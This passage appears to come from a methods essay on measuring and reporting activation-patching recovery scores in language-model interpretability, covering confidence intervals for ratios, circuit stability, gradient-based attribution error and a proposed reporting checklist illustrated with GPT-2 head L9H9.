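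Another option is to avoid the division. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, studied models that score how likely two passages are to have the same author. Each test used a reference passage, a second passage by the same author and a third by someone else. The researchers ran the model on the third passage, replaced one layer's activations with those from the second, and measured how far the score recovered. In some models the two original scores were so close that dividing by the difference between them turned tiny changes into huge percentages.

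Rank recovery is the proportion of tests in which the patched model still ranks the same-author passage above the other one. It includes only tests that the unpatched model got right, and chance is 0.5. Rank recovery passed 0.75 at layer 10 in a model that averages all its token vectors before comparing passages, and at layers 15 and 16 in two models that compare tokens or pairs of tokens directly.

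Rank recovery can't grow without limit, but like accuracy, it counts a narrow win the same as a large one, so a value of 0.9 doesn't mean that a layer carries 90% of the effect. Kulumba and colleagues went back to percentage recovery to follow how the pattern developed during training, because rank recovery was too coarse. They also reported the raw change in score, which was about ten times smaller in the model that averages its tokens.

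### Out-of-range shares as a test for interaction

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, propose using out-of-range values as a diagnostic. They studied networks that compress data into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They changed a group of input features and measured how far the compressed representation moved, then repeated the change while holding one layer at its original value. The mediated share was:

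share = (total shift − remaining shift) / total shift

They clipped the shares to between 0 and 1 and called the proportion of values that fell outside this range the "Nonlinear Interaction Strength". They argue that a perfectly linear model never produces such values. This proportion was zero in all 75 of their trained networks, which they interpret as evidence that the layers behave almost linearly.

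But a linear model with opposing routes can produce out-of-range shares. In the earlier example, the effect is +5 through the mediator and −4 around it, for a total of 1. Holding the mediator constant leaves a shift of size 4, so this formula gives (1 − 4) / 1 = −300%, even though there is no interaction.

Shares within the range don't rule out interaction either. The invented head with scores of 10, 3, 1 and 0 has shares of 10% and 70%, but interaction accounts for 6 of the 10 points.

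The count is zero because of the networks' architecture. Each layer receives information only from the one before it, so holding any layer constant blocks the entire effect. The share is therefore 100%, no matter how nonlinear the layers are. Roy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation elsewhere in the paper, but it also leaves their conclusion about linearity unsupported.

### Fieller's interval

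A model with fixed weights gives the same scores every time it runs on the same prompts, so the uncertainty in an exact recovery score comes from the choice of prompts. Another sample from the same source would give a somewhat different percentage. A confidence interval for the ratio of averages has to allow for uncertainty in both the numerator and the denominator.

The statistician Edgar Fieller found a way to do this by avoiding the division. Let I and T be the average indirect and total effects, sI and sT their standard errors, and sIT the covariance between the two averages. The covariance matters in patching because both effects use some of the same runs. If the true ratio is ρ, then I − ρT should be zero apart from sampling error, and its variance is:

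sI² − 2ρ × sIT + ρ² × sT²

We can therefore test every possible value of ρ and keep those for which I − ρT is close enough to zero:

(I − ρT)² ≤ t² × (sI² − 2ρ × sIT + ρ² × sT²)

Here t is the cutoff from Student's t-distribution, about 2 for a 95% interval with many prompts. Moving everything to one side gives a quadratic inequality:

(T² − t² × sT²) × ρ² − 2 × (I × T − t² × sIT) × ρ + (I² − t² × sI²) ≤ 0

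The first bracket is positive only if T is more than t standard errors from zero, which means the total effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. The left-hand side is then a parabola that opens upward, and the interval lies between the two points where the parabola crosses zero.

If the total effect is not distinguishable from zero, the first bracket is normally negative and the parabola opens downward. The inequality then holds for every value outside the two crossing points, or for all values if there are no crossing points. In the earlier example, the indirect effect was 2.0 ± 0.1 and the total effect was 0.2 ± 0.3. If these are 95% limits with independent errors, Fieller's method keeps every share above 399% and every share below −1,999%. This makes sense because the total effect might be slightly positive or slightly negative, so the share must be far from zero but could have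 either sign.

### Three methods on one dataset

The delta method, which Cheng and colleagues used for the proportion mediated, treats the ratio as a linear function of I and T near their estimates. With r = I / T, the interval is:

r ± t × √(sI² − 2r × sIT + r² × sT²) / |T|

The expression under the root is Fieller's variance, calculated only at the estimated ratio. The interval is symmetric around r and always finite.

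The percentile bootstrap draws a new set of pairs at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the ratio of averages. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval.

Franz compares several methods on three pairs of measurements from a study of nerve cells in the retina. The numerators are 4.87, 8.30 and 11.66, and the denominators are 6.34, 4.02 and 2.88. The averages are 8.28 and 4.41, so the ratio is 1.88. Franz leaves out the bootstrap because three pairs are too few for it, but with only 27 possible draws the interval is easy to calculate:

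| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| **Fieller** | −0.02 to 499 |
| **Delta method** | −1.9 to 5.6 |
| **Percentile bootstrap** | 0.77 to 4.05 |
| **Denominator treated as exact** | −0.03 to 3.79 |

Fieller's upper limit is so high because the average denominator is 4.34 standard errors from zero, only just above the 95% cutoff of 4.30 for three pairs. For a 99% interval the cutoff rises to 9.92, which the denominator doesn't reach, so Fieller's method excludes only the values between about −4.8 and −0.8.

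The bootstrap gives the narrowest interval of the four, although it uses no more information than the others. Its lowest ratio comes from drawing the first pair three times, and its highest from drawing the third pair three times. When all the denominators are positive, a percentile bootstrap interval can't extend beyond the smallest and largest individual ratios, however uncertain the average denominator is.

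A method that is valid in general must sometimes give unbounded results. Von Luxburg and Franz cite proofs that a method whose limits are always finite can fall short of its stated confidence level by any amount. In simulations from *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2019), delta intervals contained the true ratio much less often than stated when the denominator was close to zero. In some cases they needed more than 100,000 observations to become reasonably accurate. The percentile bootstrap seemed to do somewhat better in these simulations.

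The choice of method matters little when the total effect is large relative to its standard error. Suppose 100 prompts give an indirect effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.1 and a total effect of 10 with a standard error of 0.5, and the errors are independent. The delta method's interval is 7.8% to 12.2%, and Fieller's is 7.9% to 12.3%. As a rule of thumb, Franz accepts the delta method if the average denominator is more than three standard errors from zero, and the ordinary bootstrap if there are also more than 15 pairs.

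Reporting a share only when Fieller's interval is bounded undermines the confidence level, because the 95% of intervals that contain the true value include unbounded ones. Among the bounded intervals alone, the proportion that contain the true value can be arbitrarily low.

### How stable the circuits are

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the effects of single edges vary between prompts. In GPT-2 small, they corrupted each edge in clean runs and recorded the exact change in the outcome score. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), a gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

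The exact effects vary across prompts because the model itself responds differently to them, but their average can still be precise. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 independent prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean, and a standard deviation equal to the mean gives 10%. Instability is a greater problem when researchers use the averages to choose which edges belong in a circuit, because small changes in the averages can easily change which of several edges with similar scores pass the cutoff.

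To measure this instability, Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times and used EAP-IG to search for a circuit each time. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561 over three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B). For example, two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of 5/9, or about 0.56. The average rose to about 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones.

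The circuit also depended on the search settings. For the greater-than task in one Llama model, changing the replacement values and the method of averaging scores produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.086. Many of the circuits compared were small, some with fewer than ten edges, so a few borderline edges could change the overlap considerably. The measure also counts weak and strong edges equally, so a low overlap might reflect changes in weak edges around a stable core. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

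### Estimating effects from gradients

EAP applies attribution patching to edges. Attribution patching estimates what a patch would do without running it. Let M(a) be the outcome score when a component has activation a, and let δ be the change that the patch would make. The exact effect and the estimate are:

exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

first-order estimate = gradient of M at a, multiplied by δ

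The estimate assumes that the gradient, or slope, stays the same between the unpatched activation and the patched one. Once researchers have the activations from both prompts, one backward pass gives the gradients for every component, whereas exact patching takes a separate run for each.

Suppose the score is a³ and the patch raises a from 1 to 2. The exact effect is 8 − 1 = 7. The slope at 1 is 3, so the first-order estimate is 3. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for the curvature:

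second-order estimate = first-order estimate + ½ × δᵀHδ

H is again the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In the example, the second derivative at 1 is 6, so the added term is 3 and the estimate becomes 6. Splitting the patch into two equal steps and correcting each one gives 6.75. This reduces the error from 1 to 0.25, which is consistent with the paper's result that the error bound shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

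Here the Hessian combines the pathway's change with itself rather than with the bypass's change, as in the interaction formula. The correction therefore brings the estimate closer to the result of patching in one direction, but doesn't give the result of patching in the other.

Earlier fixes targeted the curvature inside the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's and almost uncorrelated with it, so most of the error comes from how later layers respond.

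They tested the correction on attention heads and other components in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest exact effects, they divided the average error by the range of exact effects. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | First order | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2, indirect object** | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object** | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
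| **Gemma-2-2B, factual recall** | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall** | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| **Pythia-410M, indirect object** | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The five-step correction removed most of the error on the indirect object task in GPT-2 and Llama, but little of it on factual recall. In Pythia-410M, a single correction made the estimates much worse because the patch moved the activations too far for the approximation to hold. Averaging the gradient at ten points along the patch was about as accurate as the five-step correction in most comparisons and needs the same number of backward passes.

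### Flagging unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score, the size of the correction relative to the first-order estimate:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |first-order estimate|)

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the name. In the a³ example, the score is 3 / 3 = 1, which means the error may be as large as the estimate.

In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score worked much better once the researchers excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects. In GPT-2, the score correctly flagged L4H11, one of the heads that help detect the repeated name. L4H11 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction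 moved it up to 12th.

For each head and prompt, attribution patching takes one backward pass, the single correction takes two, and the five-step version takes ten. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the heads with a reliability score of at least 0.1 gives 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. However, the reliability score as defined already contains the correction, so calculating it for every head takes most of the computation needed to correct them all. The saving is clearer if researchers use the score to decide which heads need several steps.

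Another option is to patch the flagged heads exactly. This requires one forward pass per head and prompt, which normally takes less compute than the extra backward pass for a correction, and it leaves no approximation error.

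## How to report and read a recovery score

There is no agreed standard for reporting patching results. *A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses of Randomized Trials and Observational Studies* (Lee, Cashin et al., 2021) gave epidemiologists one for mediation studies, the AGReMA statement.

### What existing guidance asks for

Nineteen experts rated possible items for AGReMA over three rounds, and 15 people then settled the list in a two-day online meeting. They produced a 25-item checklist for studies mainly about mediation and a 9-item version for studies in which mediation is a secondary analysis. Both versions include items on naming the effects of interest, stating causal assumptions, justifying the inclusion or omission of interaction terms, and reporting estimates with their uncertainty. Such a list is useful because most of the mediation studies covered in *A Systematic Review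 of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* reported no measure of uncertainty for the effect of the exposure on the mediator or of the mediator on the outcome.

Neither checklist mentions the proportion mediated. Researchers can also satisfy the item on effects of interest by writing "natural indirect effect", which may mean the PIE or the TIE. The definition in AGReMA's glossary fits both. One example that Lee and colleagues quote is more precise and describes the TIE. It compares the risk of a cardiovascular event in patients on intensive therapy with the risk they would have if their blood pressure were what standard therapy produces.

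Miller and colleagues ask researchers who study neural networks to describe their procedure exactly, decide which task they expect a circuit to perform, and check the worst cases as well as the average. Méloux and colleagues ask them to resample the prompts at least 100 times, justify their search settings, and vary the corruption. Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend using the interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it.

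These researchers agree that readers need to know exactly what was compared, but they disagree about what a change in the result means. Miller and colleagues treat a different replacement value as a different task, so a circuit that fails under the new value may still be right for the old one. Méloux and colleagues treat the same failure as a sign of fragility, although they acknowledge that changing the corruption also changes the question. A reasonable compromise is to vary the replacement within the range that the claim covers. Someone who claims that a circuit handles any pair of names should test many pairs, but doesn't need to test replacement with zeros.

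The two groups writing in 2026 give opposite accounts of what common methods measure. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call noising the default and cite the papers that introduced ACDC and EAP-IG, two methods for finding circuits. Méloux and colleagues write that studies using these methods commonly measure restoration. A paper therefore has to state which run received which values.

None of these recommendations asks for the averages of all four runs or tells researchers when a percentage would mislead.

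### A minimum report

The following list is a proposal, not an established standard:

| Item | What to state | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| **Contrast and replacement** | Both prompts, the values patched in, the token positions, the outcome score and any prompts left out | Heads that detect a repeated name look useless because both prompts repeat a name |
| **Four run averages** | Y11, Y10, Y01 and Y00 in raw units | An empty circuit gets 90% because the corrupted run already scores 9 out of 10 |
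| **Effects before ratios** | PIE, TIE and INT in the same units | A pathway looks minor in one patching direction and essential in the other |
| **Spread over prompts** | A standard deviation or, better, a plot | A head that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the rest looks inactive |
| **Intervals** | One for each effect and each ratio | A share of 1,000% depends on a total effect that may be zero |
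| **Unclipped values** | Negative shares and shares above 100% as they are | Clipping turns an average share of 0% into 25% |
| **Matched controls** | The same patch on comparable pathways, using prompts that played no part in choosing the pathway | Any change of that size would have had the same effect |

Excluding prompts can affect what a recovery score describes. Niu and colleagues studied only charts that both of their models read correctly before and after a change. Each model read both charts in a pair correctly about 95% of the time when the change was to the height of a bar, but Qwen2.5-VL did so only 72% of the time when the change was to the scale of the axis. The axis results therefore describe a more selective set of charts.

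Readers can calculate most of the scores in use from the four averages. Researchers who already patch in one direction need only one more run per pathway and prompt pair to get these averages. In a large model, doing the extra run only for the pathways named in the conclusions would be enough.

One circuit in the study by Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu shows why a report should give the effects before any ratio. The researchers compared instructions to be sycophantic with instructions not to be, and found a circuit of 9,776 edges. Its faithfulness was 16.9%, but corrupting the circuit removed 101.1% of the effect. The interaction was therefore 84% of the total effect. A reader would dismiss the circuit if shown only its faithfulness, but might think it carried the behavior alone if shown only the loss from corrupting it.

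Controls need to match the pathway in size as well as in type. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found that corrupting 3,000 selected edges lowered the log-odds of refusal from 4.9 to −9.7, while corrupting three random sets of the same size left them between 4.5 and 4.7. Niu and colleagues could rule out size as the explanation because the changed top of a bar had a larger effect than the unchanged body, even though the top covered an average of 22 image tokens and the body 53.

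### When to withhold the percentage

Researchers should not summarize a pathway with a single percentage in any of these cases:

1. The total effect is not clearly different from zero. They should report the PIE and the TIE in raw units, and look for a contrast on which the behavior is stronger.
2. The direct and indirect effects have opposite signs in either split of the total effect. They should report the signed effects.
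3. The interaction is large relative to the total effect. They should report the PIE, the TIE and the INT, and if they want percentages, give both with the patching direction next to each.

If the effect through the pathway and the rest of the effect have opposite signs, the share falls below 0% or above 100%, but a small excess may only be noise. For example, a share of 101% with an interval from 98% to 104% is not evidence that anything opposes the pathway.

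INT / TE is the gap between the two percentages, and there is no fixed threshold for calling it large. It is reasonable to call it large when the two percentages would lead to different conclusions. For example, a 10-point gap between 80% and 90% doesn't affect the claim that a pathway accounts for most of an effect, because both shares support it. With the same gap between 45% and 55%, only the 55% share supports the claim. Before they see the results, researchers should decide what difference would matter.

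Reporting raw effects without a percentage makes studies harder to compare, because logit differences vary in size between models and tasks. Readers who need a ratio can calculate one from the four averages. Researchers should also publish Fieller's interval for the ratio even when it is unbounded, because the stated confidence level no longer holds if they report only bounded intervals.

### The case against fixed cut-offs

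Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu require 85% faithfulness, and Méloux and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.8 for the average overlap of circuits from resampled prompts. Fixed thresholds prevent researchers from lowering the standard after seeing their results. They also let researchers compare the sizes of circuits that reach the same level.

But a threshold can pass one circuit and fail another when their scores barely differ. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested a refusal circuit with 8,699 edges, which failed with a faithfulness of 84.87%. A version with 2,000 more edges passed with 85.61%.

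A circuit that passes the 85% threshold also doesn't necessarily preserve more of the behavior than one that fails. When the researchers kept only the larger refusal circuit and let the model write full answers, the circuit preserved 88% of the gap in refusal rates between the normal and the corrupted model. A sycophancy circuit failed the threshold with a faithfulness of 76.8%, yet it preserved about 91% of the corresponding gap in sycophancy ratings. The two behaviors are hard to compare directly, but the example shows that a logit score of 85% doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of preserved behavior in the model's written answers. The threshold is also easier to reach with some replacement values than with others.

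The overlap threshold allows fewer differing edges in smaller circuits. Two three-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an overlap of 2/4 = 0.5 and fail. Two 100-edge circuits that differ in ten edges have an overlap of 90/110 = 0.82 and pass. This matters in practice because one of the searches by Méloux and colleagues returned a circuit with only three edges.

A circuit can be stable across search settings and still reproduce the full model's behavior poorly. For subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two search settings produced circuits with an overlap of 0.96, but each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about three quarters of the prompts. Méloux and colleagues present the 0.8 threshold as a starting point for discussion, and it is best to treat it as one. Researchers can set a threshold in advance for a particular purpose, but they should also publish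 the overlap itself and the whole curve of faithfulness against circuit size, not just whether a circuit passed.

### A sample report for L9H9

The figures that Vaidvanathan and colleagues published for L9H9, a name mover head in GPT-2 small, are almost enough for a complete report. Here ± marks a 95% interval:

| Item | Entry for L9H9 |
|---|---|
| **Contrast** | 1,000 indirect object prompts, each paired with a prompt from the same template that has three unrelated names |
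| **Outcome score** | Logit of the right name minus logit of the repeated name |
| **Replacement** | The head's output on the other prompt in the pair |
| **Run averages, relative to the clean run** | Y11 = 0, Y10 = −0.294, Y01 = −1.105, Y00 = −3.68 |
| **Total effect** | 3.68 ± 0.15 (cost of corrupting all heads) |
| **PIE** | 2.575 ± 0.073, standard deviation 1.2 |
| **TIE** | 0.294 ± 0.037, standard deviation 0.6 |
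| **INT** | −2.281 ± 0.066, standard deviation 1.1 |
| **PIE / TE, unclipped** | 70% (65% to 75%) |
| **TIE / TE, unclipped** | 8% (7% to 9%) |
| **Comparison with the other heads** | 1st of 144 by PIE, 12th by TIE |
| **Single percentage** | Withheld, because INT is −62% of the total effect |

Vaidvanathan and colleagues give no total effect for these prompts, so the 3.68 points that the model lost when they corrupted all 144 heads stand in for it. If a paper gives the total effect, that is the number to use. The absolute clean score is also missing, so the table gives the four averages relative to it.

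The standard deviations come from the intervals, whose half-width is 1.96 standard deviations divided by the square root of 1,000. The standard deviation of the TIE is twice its mean, so if the effects are roughly normally distributed, corrupting L9H9 raises the score on about three prompts in ten. The intervals for the two ratios use the delta method and assume the least favorable covariance between numerator and denominator, because the paper doesn't report it.

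The total effect is far from zero and all the direct and indirect effects are positive, so only the size of the interaction rules out a single percentage. In a paper, the result could read: "With three unrelated names in the comparison prompt, patching the clean output of L9H9 into the corrupted run restored 2.6 of the 3.7 points. Corrupting that output in the clean run removed 0.3 points."

### Claims that a score supports

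The figures for L9H9 support these sentences:

- "On this contrast, the head's clean output is sufficient to restore 70% of the logit difference." This restates the PIE.
- "The model needs the head for 8% of the logit difference, given the backups present." This restates the TIE.
- "The head makes more difference when the rest of the model is corrupted than when it is clean." This restates the negative INT.

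Other sentences sound similar but need a premise that patching L9H9 alone does not establish:

| Claim | Missing premise |
|---|---|
| "70% of the behavior is located in L9H9" | The head and the rest of the model make separate contributions that add up to the whole |
| "L9H9 hardly matters, because the model loses only 8% without it" | No other component compensates when researchers corrupt the head |
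| "Corrupting L9H9 and L10H2 together costs 0.35 points" | The losses from the two heads add up |
| "L9H9 works out which name is right" | The head produces this information instead of receiving it from earlier heads |
| "GPT-2 small relies on L9H9 to identify indirect objects" | The result also holds for other kinds of sentences and other comparison prompts |

The claim that 70% of the behavior is located in L9H9 is inconsistent with the same data. With the head corrupted, the rest of the model still produces 3.39 of the 3.68 points, or 92%. If the claim were true, only 30% should remain.

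Losses from corrupting separate heads also don't always add. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured a positive cross term between L9H9 and the backup head L10H2. Corrupting both causes a loss of 0.49 points, about 40% more than the sum of the losses from corrupting each alone.

### Three papers from 2026

No paper could have followed a proposal that didn't exist when its authors wrote it. Even so, comparing recent work with the list shows which items researchers already report and which they tend to leave out:

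| Item | Vaidvanathan and colleagues | Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu | Niu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contrast and replacement** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Four run averages** | No | Only for some experiments, and incomplete | No |
| **PIE, TIE and INT** | All three | PIE and TIE as percentages, no INT | PIE as a percentage |
| **Spread over prompts** | Indirectly, through the intervals | No | Partly |
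| **Intervals** | Yes | For behavior, but seldom for circuit scores | Yes |
| **Unclipped values** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Matched controls** | Comparison with all other heads | For most circuits | Yes |

Vaidvanathan and colleagues report the effects themselves most fully, listing the PIE, TIE and INT of all 26 heads in the circuit, with intervals. Their main omissions are the run averages and the total effect, so readers can see each effect's size in points but need a substitute denominator to turn it into a share.

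Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu patch in both directions, so readers can calculate the interaction, which the paper omits, by subtracting one percentage from the other. It is −5% of the total effect for a 699-edge circuit that rebuilds the model's refusal signal, and 84% for the sycophancy circuit described above. Reporting the interaction would have made clear that the refusal circuit works almost independently of the rest of the model, while the sycophancy circuit depends heavily on the rest. The researchers are careful to call the sycophancy circuit necessary but not sufficient under their intervention, and they acknowledge that they did not compare its effect on the model's answers with that of a random circuit of the same size.

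Niu and colleagues have the strongest controls of the three. They calculated intervals in two ways, one of which accounts for some questions being about the same chart, and they report that the changed top of the bar had a larger effect than the body on about 95% of questions. But the results in their main text all come from restoring information in a corrupted run, so they show that restoring the top of the bar can recover the right answer but don't show that the model fails without it.

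The percentages for parts of the bar also sum to more than the percentage for the whole bar. With the coarser of two ways of matching the image to tokens, restoring the changed top in Qwen2.5-VL recovered 91% of the effect and restoring the unchanged body recovered 42%, but restoring the whole bar recovered only 95%. Some of the excess may arise because tokens at the boundary belong to both regions. The rest would mean that the two regions carry some of the same information. Corrupting each region separately in a clean run would show how well the model does without it.
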